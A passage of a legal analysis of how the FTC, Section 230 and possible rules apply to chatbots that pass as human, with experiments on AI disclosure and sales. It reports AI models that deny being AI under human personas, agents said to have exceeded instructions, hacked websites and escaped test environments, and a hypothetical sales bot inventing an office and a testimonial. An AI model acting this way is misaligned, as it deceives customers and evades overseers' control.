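A developer is still liable for what it says about its own product. The FTC wrote in the order that it would continue to act against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do. State officials can make similar claims under state law. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT because it offers the chatbot directly to the public.

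A vendor that builds a bot to pass as a person is also exposed to liability. If a software company sells "Emma" as a finished product, with the woman's photograph, the typing delays and an instruction never to admit to being AI, it has supplied deceptive sales material, much as Winsted supplied false labels. The pencil comparison does not help it. The company that built the underlying model is much less directly involved in the deception.

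A toolmaker can also lose its protection if it knows about fraud. Neovi's check-writing website had honest uses, but the company was still liable because it had reason to know about the fraud. The current FTC leadership is still pursuing such cases. Mufarrige (2026), the agency's head of consumer protection, said in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* that it was pursuing firms that help dishonest merchants take payments. One of his examples was Paddle, a payment company that agreed in 2025 to pay $5 million to settle charges that included facilitating tech-support scams. A developer that keeps serving a customer after receiving proof that the customer's bots are defrauding people would be in a similar position.

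The Rytr order offers little guidance on false statements that no one asked a bot to make. Gausen and colleagues found that an ordinary human persona often stops a model from admitting that it is AI, and a developer may know this about its own model from testing. Under the order's reading of the law, this general knowledge is probably not enough to make the developer liable, because the developer must have reason to know what a particular customer will do. The FTC would have a simpler case if the developer had promised deployers that its model always identifies itself as AI, because that would be a false claim about its own product.

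### Ferguson on agents

On September 25, 2026, Ferguson spoke at a Reuters event in Austin about AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that he objected to talk of agents that "break loose" and follow a will of their own. He argued that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the records had shown the systems carrying out instructions. He also raised the possibility of applying to AI developers the authority that the FTC has over businesses that keep data breaches secret.

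Readers disagreed about which companies Ferguson had in mind. In Hennis's account, Reuters took the remarks to be about developers that instruct agents, while PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) took them to be about businesses that use agents. Hennis thinks the logic applies to whoever gave the instruction, often the deployer's own staff. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, goes further, seeing "a de facto federal standard" under which companies will need detailed logs of who authorized each task. Keeping such logs is sensible, but conference remarks do not create a standard, and Ferguson said this was not the time for new laws.

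Ferguson's remarks on responsibility for AI are more consistent with his Rytr dissent than their tone suggests. In both, he treats AI as a tool and holds the person using it responsible. He opposed holding a toolmaker liable for its customers' lies, and in the remarks he says users cannot blame the tool. A developer that runs its own agents is the user, so the pencil comparison does not shield it.

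The two positions lead to different results when an agent does something nobody told it to do. The Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported that companies had disclosed agents "going beyond human instructions" and hacking outside websites. Ferguson's answer depends on that description being wrong, and even accurate logs may not settle whether it is. If a company tells Emma to sell as many service plans as possible and Emma invents a Denver office, the log will show an instruction to sell and a lie that no one ordered. The deployer is liable for the deception whether or not anyone ordered the lie, but the question matters much more to a developer whose model produced the lie while working for someone else. The tool comparison does not resolve whether that developer should be liable, and the Rytr order suggests that it usually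 should not be.

### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

Five days after Ferguson's remarks, the FTC confirmed that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for months. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also lists METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, as a target. But Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), summarizing CBS News, says only that the agency planned to request information from METR. METR is more likely to be a witness than a defendant, because Section 5 generally does not cover nonprofits.

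The FTC has not said which conduct might be illegal. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that it focuses on possible consumer protection violations and that the agency plans to make top AI executives testify about their products. The FTC's request for marketing materials fits an ordinary deception case, in which a company promised stronger safeguards than it had. An unfairness case over the hacking would be more ambitious, because the FTC would have to show substantial injury to consumers as well as damage to the websites. Testimony could help the agency establish what individual executives knew.

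Companies can learn little from this about what a chatbot may say to a customer. The reported incidents involve agents that got out of test environments, and the investigation had apparently produced no charges by early December 2026. Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not become an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The investigation may show how far he thinks the agency can use Section 5 without becoming one.

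### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230, which defeated the FTC's fake-admirer claims against Match, covers only information that someone else provided. A social network therefore has a strong defense when a stranger runs an undisclosed bot on it. The protection ends if the service is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

Two FTC cases show how a company can lose its Section 230 defense. Accusearch sold private telephone records that outside researchers had obtained for it. In 2009 the Tenth Circuit held that Accusearch had helped develop the unlawful content by soliciting and paying for it. LeadClick ran a network of marketers, some of whom promoted diet products through fake news sites. In 2016 the Second Circuit held that LeadClick had no Section 230 defense and was liable for its own deception, because it knew about the sites and had taken part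 in the scheme.

Whether a company's own chatbot gets the protection depends on who creates the text. A company can argue that its model was trained on other people's writing and only responds to what the user types. It can also cite *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), in which the D.C. Circuit protected Google when it turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. But the scammers had supplied the information that Google's pins showed. When Emma says she works in Denver, no one else has supplied that information, so the company that runs her looks like at least a part-creator of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* that AI-generated content of this kind would not be protected, but the Court did not decide the point.

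Liability could differ for other kinds of text. A company whose chatbot accurately quotes a false review from a website has a much better claim to protection than one whose chatbot makes up a review. On companion apps, a user may create a character who claims to be a licensed therapist, and the company's model then writes everything the character says. The company could plausibly claim protection for the user's description but would have trouble claiming it for the character's replies.

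A deployer might argue that Emma's words are somebody else's information because the developer's model provided them. This defense should fail when the deployer chose the persona, wrote the instructions and used the replies to sell its own goods. Otherwise a company could escape liability for its own advertising by having another company's software write it.

No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers generated text. Character Technologies did not rely on it when it tried and failed in 2025 to get a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide dismissed, and the parties later settled. OpenAI raised it in November 2025 in its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to remove the protection from claims involving generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it without a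 vote. A 2025 bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

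## What a bot must disclose, and what disclosure achieves

Section 5 requires a company to disclose that its bot is software only if silence would mislead customers or unfairly injure them. The FTC expects this disclosure to be "clear and conspicuous". Disclosure does not necessarily help anyone, however. In a 2019 experiment, telling customers that a sales caller was a bot eliminated most of its sales. In a 2026 experiment on persuasion, an AI label made no measurable difference.

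### The clear and conspicuous standard

*How to Make Effective Disclosures in Digital Advertising* (2013), the FTC staff's guide to the standard, says the ultimate test is whether consumers actually receive the information. Font size and position matter only as means to that end. The staff advised companies to place a disclosure close to the claim it qualifies rather than in the terms of use, show it before the customer decides to buy, and repeat it where customers can take several routes through a website. They also warned that a disclosure cannot cure a false claim, and that a company should not run an advertisement on a platform that leaves no room for a necessary disclosure.

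The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define a clear and conspicuous disclosure as one that is difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online, it should also be unavoidable. The guides interpret Section 5 for endorsements and do not have the force of law. The FTC's rule on fake reviews, which does have the force of law, contains a similar definition. Under that rule, which the FTC attached to a template *Warning Letter* (2025), a disclosure is also not clear and conspicuous if the consumer has to click a link or hover over an icon to see it.

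Neither text was written for bots. In *The FTC's Unavoidable Clear and Conspicuous Standard*, Public Citizen suggested that the "unavoidable" test should apply beyond endorsements, because the FTC based the test on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. That seems right, since a customer who never sees a disclosure learns nothing from it, whatever its subject. A company could still object that the FTC had given it no notice that the test applied.

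California's 2018 bot law uses similar language. It requires the disclosure to be clear, conspicuous and "reasonably designed to inform" the people the bot talks to (*I Smell a Bot*). The law does not define those words, but its legislative history cites the FTC's standards for online advertising, as Anscombe, Sheridan and Brooks (2018) note in *No Bots About It*. A disclosure that meets the FTC's standards would therefore probably meet California's too.

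### Text chat, phone calls and social media

The sentence "You're chatting with an AI assistant" should be enough disclosure in a shop's chat window if it appears in plain type above the first message, but not if the customer has to tap an icon to see it. The review rule also requires the disclosure in every language in which the company makes the claim that requires it. Language models complicate this because a bot can switch to Spanish when the customer does, while the banner above the chat stays in English.

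Nothing else in the conversation may contradict the disclosure. A bot labeled "AI assistant" contradicts the label if it mentions driving to work. A photograph of a smiling employee beside the label is less clearly a contradiction, but the company would be wise to remove it.

Gausen and colleagues reproduced the small-type labels that Character.AI and Claude displayed in January 2026. They suggest the design may be intended to preserve immersion while technically meeting transparency requirements. Small type probably does little harm on a service that people visit to talk to an AI. It would be much riskier on a bank's website, where customers may expect to be talking to staff.

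On a phone call, the disclosure has to be spoken, at a volume and speed that ordinary people can follow. A notice on the company's website does not inform the person on the call. A listener who hears "This call uses automated technology" might reasonably think it refers to a recording system and not realize that the voice itself is automated. If a human employee transfers the call to a bot partway through, the company needs to tell the customer then.

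For social media, the closest guidance is the FTC's example of an influencer who is paid to promote a vitamin and discloses the payment only on a profile page. The FTC considers that inadequate because people who see the posts could easily miss it. By the same reasoning, the word "bot" in an account's biography would not inform someone who sees its posts in a feed, but a label on each post would. An account that exists to inflate a follower count would be deceptive even with a label, because the count itself is false.

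### Four designs

A notice at the start of a conversation is easy to provide and reaches every user. But it doesn't help people who return a week later and have forgotten it, and it does little in a companion relationship that lasts for months. Companies can repeat the notice to remind users, but people stop noticing familiar warnings. Gausen and colleagues add that regular interruptions spoil role-play for users who have chosen it.

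A label on a bot's account stays visible without interrupting anyone, but people who see only a copied post will miss it. The deployer also has to add the label, and a fraudster will leave it off. Gausen and colleagues therefore prefer to train the model itself to answer honestly when asked. They would let a chatbot answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which they treat as a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?". They rejected the idea of a standard phrase that would make any bot identify itself, because few people would know it and fraudsters would know what to disable.

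An honest answer helps only people who ask. Someone who hears a cloned voice pleading for ransom money is unlikely to ask whether it is software. A deployer can also suppress the answer, as the tests of model honesty showed. The designs work best together because a notice can reach people who never think to ask, and an honest answer can help people who missed the notice.

### What disclosure does to sales

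The best-known experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates modern language models. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive highly structured sales calls from either a bot or a human worker. Customers called by a bot were told so at the start, after the conversation, after buying, or not at all. Undisclosed bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

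The researchers found that companies could reduce the loss by disclosing later. This finding is useful to marketers but hard to reconcile with Section 5. FTC staff want companies to disclose before consumers decide to buy, and under *Carter Products* even a disclosure before payment may come too late.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues tested cooperation instead of sales in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each person played with either a human or a bot, and the researchers told half the players truthfully which it was and lied to the other half. Overall, people cooperated 46 percent of the time with bots and 41 percent with humans. Revealing that the partner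 was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which erased the bot's advantage. Players did not become more cooperative with a disclosed bot as they gained experience. Telling another 190 people that they would do better to treat the bot as a human made no difference.

The penalty was smaller in a later field experiment. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) studied calls to 11,000 drivers by the voice bot of YunYou Freight, a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the chance of a response by about 11 percent. Adding interjections and filler words such as "um" raised it by more than 5.6 percent, and they still helped when the bot had disclosed that it was a bot. The paper's manuscript number dates from 2022, so the results are weak evidence about current voice models. They should still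 concern regulators, because a company can comply with a disclosure rule and win back some of the lost trust by making its bot sound more human.

The most recent sales figures come from *Selling in the Wild*, in which Tannenbaum (2026) tested his own company's sales agent on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The chat window displayed the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26 percent of visitors who engaged with the agent then bought or booked, compared with 11.20 percent of those who engaged with staff. Each conversation with the agent cost 1.8 percent as much as one with staff.

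Every version of the agent disclosed that it was AI, so the trial did not measure how disclosure affected purchases. Its results still make the 79.7 percent drop found in 2019 hard to believe in this setting. If the label had reduced purchases that much, an unlabelled version would have converted about 55 percent of its customers, five times the rate of the human staff. A smaller drop is quite possible. Shoppers who dislike bots may have seen the label and never typed anything, which would leave them out of the comparison. People who open a chat window are also likely to be more receptive than people who pick up a sales call.

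### Information or prejudice

When sales drop after disclosure, buyers may be acting on information that matters to them, or they may be turning down something good because of a prejudice against machines.

Luo and colleagues thought prejudice against bots was the more likely explanation, since the bots were objectively competent. In a press release, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), Luo added that bots benefit consumers because companies save on labor and can charge less. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compared hiding a bot's identity to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen, where the jury chooses better because it doesn't know who is playing. They conceded that people would have to agree to such a policy in advance, because a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without giving itself away.

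On the other side, the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a right to know in most situations. He said that dealing with another person has social and psychological benefits that are hard to quantify and easy for developers to ignore in the pursuit of efficiency.

The game provides much better evidence of prejudice than the sales calls do. Players who cooperated more with bots earned more (a correlation of 0.58), so distrust probably cost them money. The sales bots were competent at selling, but the calls were about loan renewals, so a customer who hung up lost a good service only if she needed the loan.

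Which of these explanations is right hardly matters for materiality, because even a foolish preference counts. A fact that stops four buyers in five from buying is material on any definition. Test results could also help a company. If its labelled and unlabelled bots sell equally well in a proper trial, it has good evidence that the bot's identity did not affect its customers' choices.

Under the unfairness test, it matters why disclosure reduces sales. Suppose 1,000 people would take a loan from an undisclosed bot and only 200 from a disclosed one. If the loan would have left each of the other 800 people $50 worse off, failing to disclose the bot causes $40,000 of injury. If it would have left them each $50 better off, disclosure costs consumers $40,000. Sales fall by the same amount in both cases, so the FTC could learn much more about which case it faced from cancellations, complaints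 and early repayments.

Luo's point about labor costs is also weaker now. In his data, a disclosed bot sold about as much as an inexperienced worker, so a company required to disclose might have gone back to hiring people and given up the savings. If Tannenbaum's results hold up elsewhere, a company can label its bot, keep most of the savings and sell as much as it would with human staff.

### People who already know

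Telling people that they are talking to a bot cannot do much if they already know it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In July 2026, days before an EU duty to tell users that they are dealing with an AI took effect, they had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat, and a third saw the label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

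Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a label disclosing that the chatbot was an AI. Almost everyone who saw the label remembered it, but 98 to 99 percent of participants in every group, including the one with no disclosure, knew that they had talked to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's instructions cut the increase to 6.3 points. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

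The researchers tested political issues on which people had already proved persuadable. They also tested the disclosure of aim, method and concealment together, so it is unclear which part produced the effect. The effect may fade as people get used to the disclosure.

A shopping experiment gives less reason for optimism about disclosing intent. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly made one book in five "sponsored". The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, and how accurately they could afterwards name the books the system had promoted. People who noticed no promotion scored zero for accuracy.

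| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

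The warning and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. What people learned may explain why the result differed from that of the political experiment. Salvi and colleagues gave a general warning that the chatbot would promote some products, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr let people read the instructions given to the chatbot. People may also care less about being steered toward a novel than toward a policy.

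The injury in the book experiment was small. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and when they learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The FTC would have trouble calling that injury substantial. The same technique could cost people far more if it were used to sell insurance or loans.

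Covert persuasion can have little effect even over a long period. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert bot had few chances to argue, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mention the subject. A shopping assistant doesn't have this problem, since its users come to discuss what to buy.

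None of these experiments measured attachment to a companion chatbot. The reasoning still applies in part, because users of a companion app already know that it is software, so a reminder adds no new information. A repeated notice might still help a child or a user who has lost track of what is real. For everyone else, it would probably be more useful to disclose that the company profits from longer conversations and has designed the chatbot's goodbyes to prolong them.

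### Checking compliance

An audit of bot disclosure must first establish who has a duty to disclose. A missing label does not prove a violation of California's law, which requires an intent to mislead. Anscombe and colleagues thought retailers could reasonably argue that the law does not cover customer-service bots, because they do not encourage a sale. An auditor would need to know what the bot was for and what the company intended, and could not learn either from the chat alone.

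The tests by Gausen and colleagues come close to an audit, but they measured how models respond to the researchers' own prompts, not whether companies obey the law. In March 2026, they wrote that the field lacked evidence on whether deployed systems meet any clear standard of disclosure in live conversation. Their results suggest that an auditor collecting this evidence would have to call a company's phone line as well as type into its website, because GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while Hume's model showed no consistent pattern. Labels are harder to check at scale because each deployer designs its own and no central platform holds them all.

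### Stronger remedies

A regulator could ban human personas in settings where trusting a chatbot is most dangerous, such as medical or financial advice and services for children. Part of this ban already exists. If a disclosure cannot cure a false claim, a chatbot that falsely claims to have completed a medical residency breaks the law even with an AI label. A wider ban would also cover human photographs, life stories and perhaps deliberate "ums". It would remove the personas that make models less likely to disclose that they are AI. But it would have to allow fiction and role-play, and banning human first names would add little.

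A right to reach a human would help customers when the bot cannot solve their problem and they have nowhere else to go, whether or not they knew they were talking to a bot. Disclosure does not address this harm. The technology is ordinary, and Tannenbaum's agent could transfer a customer to a person on request. But if a bot's conversation costs 1.8 percent as much as an employee's, each customer who insists on a person costs the company about 55 times as much. A right limited to cancellations, billing disputes and emergencies would therefore be easier to defend than a general one. Under Section 5 as it stands, the FTC could act against a company that promised human help and did not provide it, but it would struggle to show that a company deceives customers merely by having no staff for them to talk to.

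Paul Ohm, a law professor, has proposed a duty of forthrightness. According to *I Smell a Bot*, his article *Forthright Code* treats transparency as a desirable attribute of a system and forthrightness as an obligation on the company that develops or uses it. The comment adds that such a duty might make large platforms information fiduciaries, which would owe their users something like the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. A forthright company would volunteer what the customer needs to know, including that its sales bot is software and has been instructed to push the service plan.

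The political experiment supports Ohm's idea, because disclosing the bot's instructions worked and disclosing that it was an AI did not. The book experiment suggests that a vague admission of commercial purpose would not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also note that a company can misreport its own purposes, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Forthrightness would require much more than current deception law, which allows a seller to stay silent unless the silence conveys something false. The FTC's July 2026 proposal on undisclosed steering moves in Ohm's direction, but only where users would not expect the bot's hidden objective. Most shoppers expect a shop's bot to try to sell them things, so the proposal might not require the shop to disclose that it instructed its bot to push the service plan.

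## How the FTC or Congress could turn the theory into binding rules

Section 5 does not mention bots, so a company deciding whether to label its chatbot must infer the answer from cases about tractors, shaving cream and dating sites. The FTC could give a clearer answer by suing one company, putting many companies on notice, or writing a rule, and Congress could pass a statute. These routes differ mainly in how much work they require before taking effect and how much money a violator can lose.

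| Route | What it takes | Whom it binds | Money at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case and consent order | A complaint, and the company's agreement | The parties named | Whatever the company agrees to pay, plus fines if it breaks the order |
| Notice of penalty offenses | A litigated FTC order against one company, then notice to others | Companies that know about the order | Fines |
| Trade regulation rule | Evidence that the practice is prevalent, two rounds of comment and often a hearing | Everyone within the FTC's jurisdiction | Fines and refunds |
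| Statute | A vote of both houses and the president's signature | Anyone Congress chooses | Whatever Congress provides |

### Fines and refunds after *AMG*

A first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine because, under the statute, the FTC issues an order first. The agency brings a case before its own administrative judge, the commissioners review the result, and a company that loses gets an order to stop. The company faces civil penalties only if it then breaks the order. Warning a company before fining it makes some sense when the ban is this broad, but it also lets the company profit from a practice until the FTC acts.

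For decades the FTC avoided this problem by suing directly in federal court. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets a judge issue a permanent injunction, and the agency asked judges to order refunds at the same time. This was its main way of getting money for first violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The Supreme Court ended the practice in April 2021, when it unanimously reversed an order requiring the payday lender Scott Tucker to pay $1.27 billion. It held that the power to issue injunctions does not include a power to order refunds or take away profits.

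The FTC can still get refunds under Section 19, but the process is slower. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains that the agency must first obtain a cease-and-desist order in its own proceedings, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is easy to show against a company selling fake admirers, but much harder against the company behind Emma, because its service plan was real and its managers may have thought a friendly name was harmless.

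If a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency can skip both steps and sue for refunds, a power that *AMG* left intact, as Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process* notes. It can also seek a fine if the company knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited what it did.

In the deception example, the false impression that Emma was a person led to 1,400 sales worth $84,000. Without a rule, the company could fight the case for years, pay no fine and quite possibly keep the money. A rule would let the FTC sue for the $84,000 at once and seek up to $53,088 per violation, the maximum it cited in the Sendit case. If a court counted each sale as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $74 million. No judge would award that much over $84,000 of filter plans, since the statute requires courts to consider how culpable a company is and what it can pay. But the possible penalty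 would still lead the company's lawyers to advise labeling Emma as a bot.

### The notice of penalty offenses

The FTC can sometimes fine first-time violators without a rule. If it has found a practice unfair or deceptive in a litigated case and issued a final order, it can seek fines from any other company that knows about the finding and still engages in the practice. To establish that knowledge, it mails companies a "notice of penalty offenses" describing the earlier cases.

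The FTC cannot currently use this route against undisclosed bots because consent orders do not count, and its cases over fake profiles and fake messages have produced settlements and one dismissal but no litigated FTC order. Existing notices do cover some of what bots say. In 2021 the FTC sent more than 700 companies a notice about endorsements, which lists falsely claiming that an endorser has used the product among the prohibited practices. If the filter company received that notice and Emma tells a customer she has had the service plan for two years, the company could face a fine for the false testimonial, but not for letting the customer think Emma is a person.

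To close that gap, the FTC would have to litigate one case like Emma's to a final order, and could then send notices to every large retailer in the country. This would take less evidence than a rule, because the agency would have to prove the conduct of only one company, not a whole industry. However, each company it later sued could contest the facts anew and ask the court to review the FTC's legal conclusion. The fines also would not come with refunds.

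### How the FTC makes a rule

The FTC writes trade regulation rules under Section 18 of the FTC Act, which Congress added in the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975. The procedure is more demanding than the one most agencies use, which requires little more than publishing a proposal and considering the comments.

The FTC starts with an advance notice that describes the problem and invites comments. It then publishes the exact text of the proposed rule, any alternatives and its reasons, as OpenJurist's *15 USC 57a* sets out. It may publish this proposal only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. That belief must be based on cease-and-desist orders the FTC has already issued against the practice or on other information indicating a widespread pattern.

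Interested parties can then ask for an informal hearing, where they may cross-examine one another's witnesses if important facts are in dispute. When it issues the final rule, the FTC must explain how prevalent the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and how the rule will affect consumers and small businesses. Opponents have 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court, which can strike it down if the record lacks substantial evidence for it.

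A rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year also needs a preliminary analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. The FTC skipped this step for its "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions because it estimated that the effect would be under $100 million, but its own hearing officer disagreed. In July 2025 the Eighth Circuit threw out the whole rule because the public had never had a preliminary analysis to comment on.

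People disagree about how much of the burden Congress created. In *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, Lubbers (2016) compared how long the FTC took to finish rules under this special procedure and under the ordinary one, and argued for removing the special procedure. In a statement on its 2021 procedural changes, the FTC put more of the blame on limits it had imposed on itself in the 1980s. The advertisers' association ANA (2024) objected that the changes concentrated control in the chair's office and removed steps that had helped produce bipartisan rules.

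The two rules the FTC finished in 2024 suggest that the rulemaking procedure is workable when few people defend the practice being banned. The impersonation rule took about 26 months from advance notice to final rule, and the fake reviews rule took about 22. A rule against giving sales bots first names would meet more opposition than a rule against posing as the tax authorities, because many companies would defend the practice.

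### What the 2024 rules already cover

The impersonation rule bans posing as a government agency or a business, or falsely claiming an affiliation with one. It applies to software as well as people, so a bot that calls a pensioner and claims to be from the Social Security Administration violates it. The rule does not ban posing as an individual. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to cover impersonation of individuals, as well as companies that supply tools they know, or have reason to know, will be used for impersonation. The FTC appears to have adopted neither change.

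A court would probably consider it a stretch to apply the rule to Emma. The FTC wrote the rule to stop outsiders from using a real organization's name, and Emma speaks for the filter company with its full approval. The FTC could still try to argue that the words cover her, because the rule defines a business's "officer" to include its employees and Emma falsely poses as one.

The rule on reviews bans fake indicators of social media influence, which it expressly defines to include followers, likes and views generated by bots. A company may not sell them if it knows or should know that they are fake and that buyers can use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. Buyers are liable under a similar test, but the ban does not cover followers bought only for vanity. If the rule had existed in 2019, the FTC could have sought fines against Devumi without relying on the theory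 of means and instrumentalities.

The same rule prohibits a business from creating a testimonial by someone who does not exist or has never used the product. This would cover a bot that posts as a happy customer. It arguably also covers Emma's claim to have had the service plan for two years, since a testimonial under the rule includes any promotional message that consumers are likely to take as a customer's experience. If Emma says only that the plan costs $60, the rule does not apply, however human she seems. All five commissioners, including Ferguson, voted for the rule.

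### What a bot-disclosure rule would have to prove

A narrow rule might prohibit businesses from stating or implying that a bot selling something is a person. The FTC could defend this rule easily because it would restate existing deception law. The rule would still help the FTC obtain fines and refunds, but it would leave unclear whether an unlabelled chat box is deceptive.

A broader rule would require every sales bot to identify itself at the start. Under current law, an unlabelled bot is not always deceptive. But Section 18 lets the FTC's rules include requirements to prevent deception as well as bans on it, so the agency could defend mandatory labels as a preventive measure. It would first have to define the deceptive practice specifically. In *Katharine Gibbs School v. FTC* (1979), the Second Circuit struck down a rule on vocational schools because the agency had listed requirements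 and treated any breach as unfair or deceptive, without defining the misconduct the requirements were meant to prevent. A bot rule written the same way would risk being struck down too.

The FTC would need new evidence to prove prevalence. Most of its settlements over fake people are court orders against dating and messaging companies, so they are weak evidence about online shops. The tests by Gausen and colleagues did not cover companies' own bots, so the FTC would need an audit. An audit might find, for example, that 240 of 1,000 retailers gave their chatbots a human name and photograph without labeling them as bots. That finding, together with a survey showing that many customers mistook these bots for staff, would make a strong case that the practice is widespread. If the audit found only 15, the industry would reply that a few ordinary lawsuits could solve the problem.

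The evidence on materiality varies by setting. Disclosure eliminated most sales in the 2019 telephone experiment, but Tannenbaum's labelled chat agent sold as much as human staff. An appeals court could find substantial evidence for a rule on phone calls but not for one on chat windows. The FTC might therefore do better to start with calls and advice about money or health, where customers are most likely to care who is speaking.

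The FTC should not assume that a rule would have little economic effect just because a label costs almost nothing to add. Americans spend more than $1 trillion a year in online shops, so a general rule on sales bots would reach the $100 million threshold if it shifted one dollar in 10,000 of that spending. After the click-to-cancel decision, the agency would be unwise to skip the preliminary analysis.

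### Bots outside the FTC's reach

An FTC rule cannot extend beyond the FTC's jurisdiction. Section 5 covers acts in or affecting commerce, so it generally doesn't cover a bot that poses as a voter and argues about immigration. The FTC might reach some of these bots by pursuing the firms that sell them, as Chopra suggested, but it still could not reach a volunteer who runs a thousand accounts for free.

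Most nonprofit organizations are exempt too. If a nonprofit hospital's chatbot pretends to be a nurse, the FTC generally cannot sue the hospital. The FTC could sue the software company that designed the bot to pass as a nurse, if that company is for-profit and the means-and-instrumentalities theory applies.

The FTC Act also excludes banks, savings institutions and federal credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau covers many of them and has power over "abusive" practices. In 2023 the bureau warned banks that they could break the law if their chatbots gave wrong answers or blocked access to human staff. The bureau has been much less active since early 2025, so its power over abusive practices is of limited practical use now.

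The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) is responsible for common carriers, such as phone companies when they provide phone service. It also regulates certain automated calls no matter who makes them, so its rules cover some political bots. In February 2024 it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. It later fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. A caller with consent must say which business is calling but doesn't have to disclose that the voice is synthetic. The FCC proposed requiring that disclosure in 2024.

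### How Congress borrows the FTC's powers

Congress can require disclosure without making the FTC prove that silence is deceptive or that the practice is prevalent. Most of the current bills do this with a standard clause. The U.S. Senate's *Senior Chatbot Protection Act of 2026* (2026), for example, provides that a violation "shall be treated as a violation of a rule" defining an unfair or deceptive practice under Section 18.

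The clause gives the statute the same effect as an FTC rule that has already survived every challenge. The agency can seek fines for a first violation and go directly to court for refunds. The company cannot argue that customers were not misled or did not care. Congress used the same technique in the children's privacy law and ROSCA.

The clause usually applies the FTC's ordinary limits as well as its powers. A bill that uses it without further wording would not cover most nonprofits or banks, so a sponsor who wants to include them has to say so in the bill.

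### Bills on bots and chatbots

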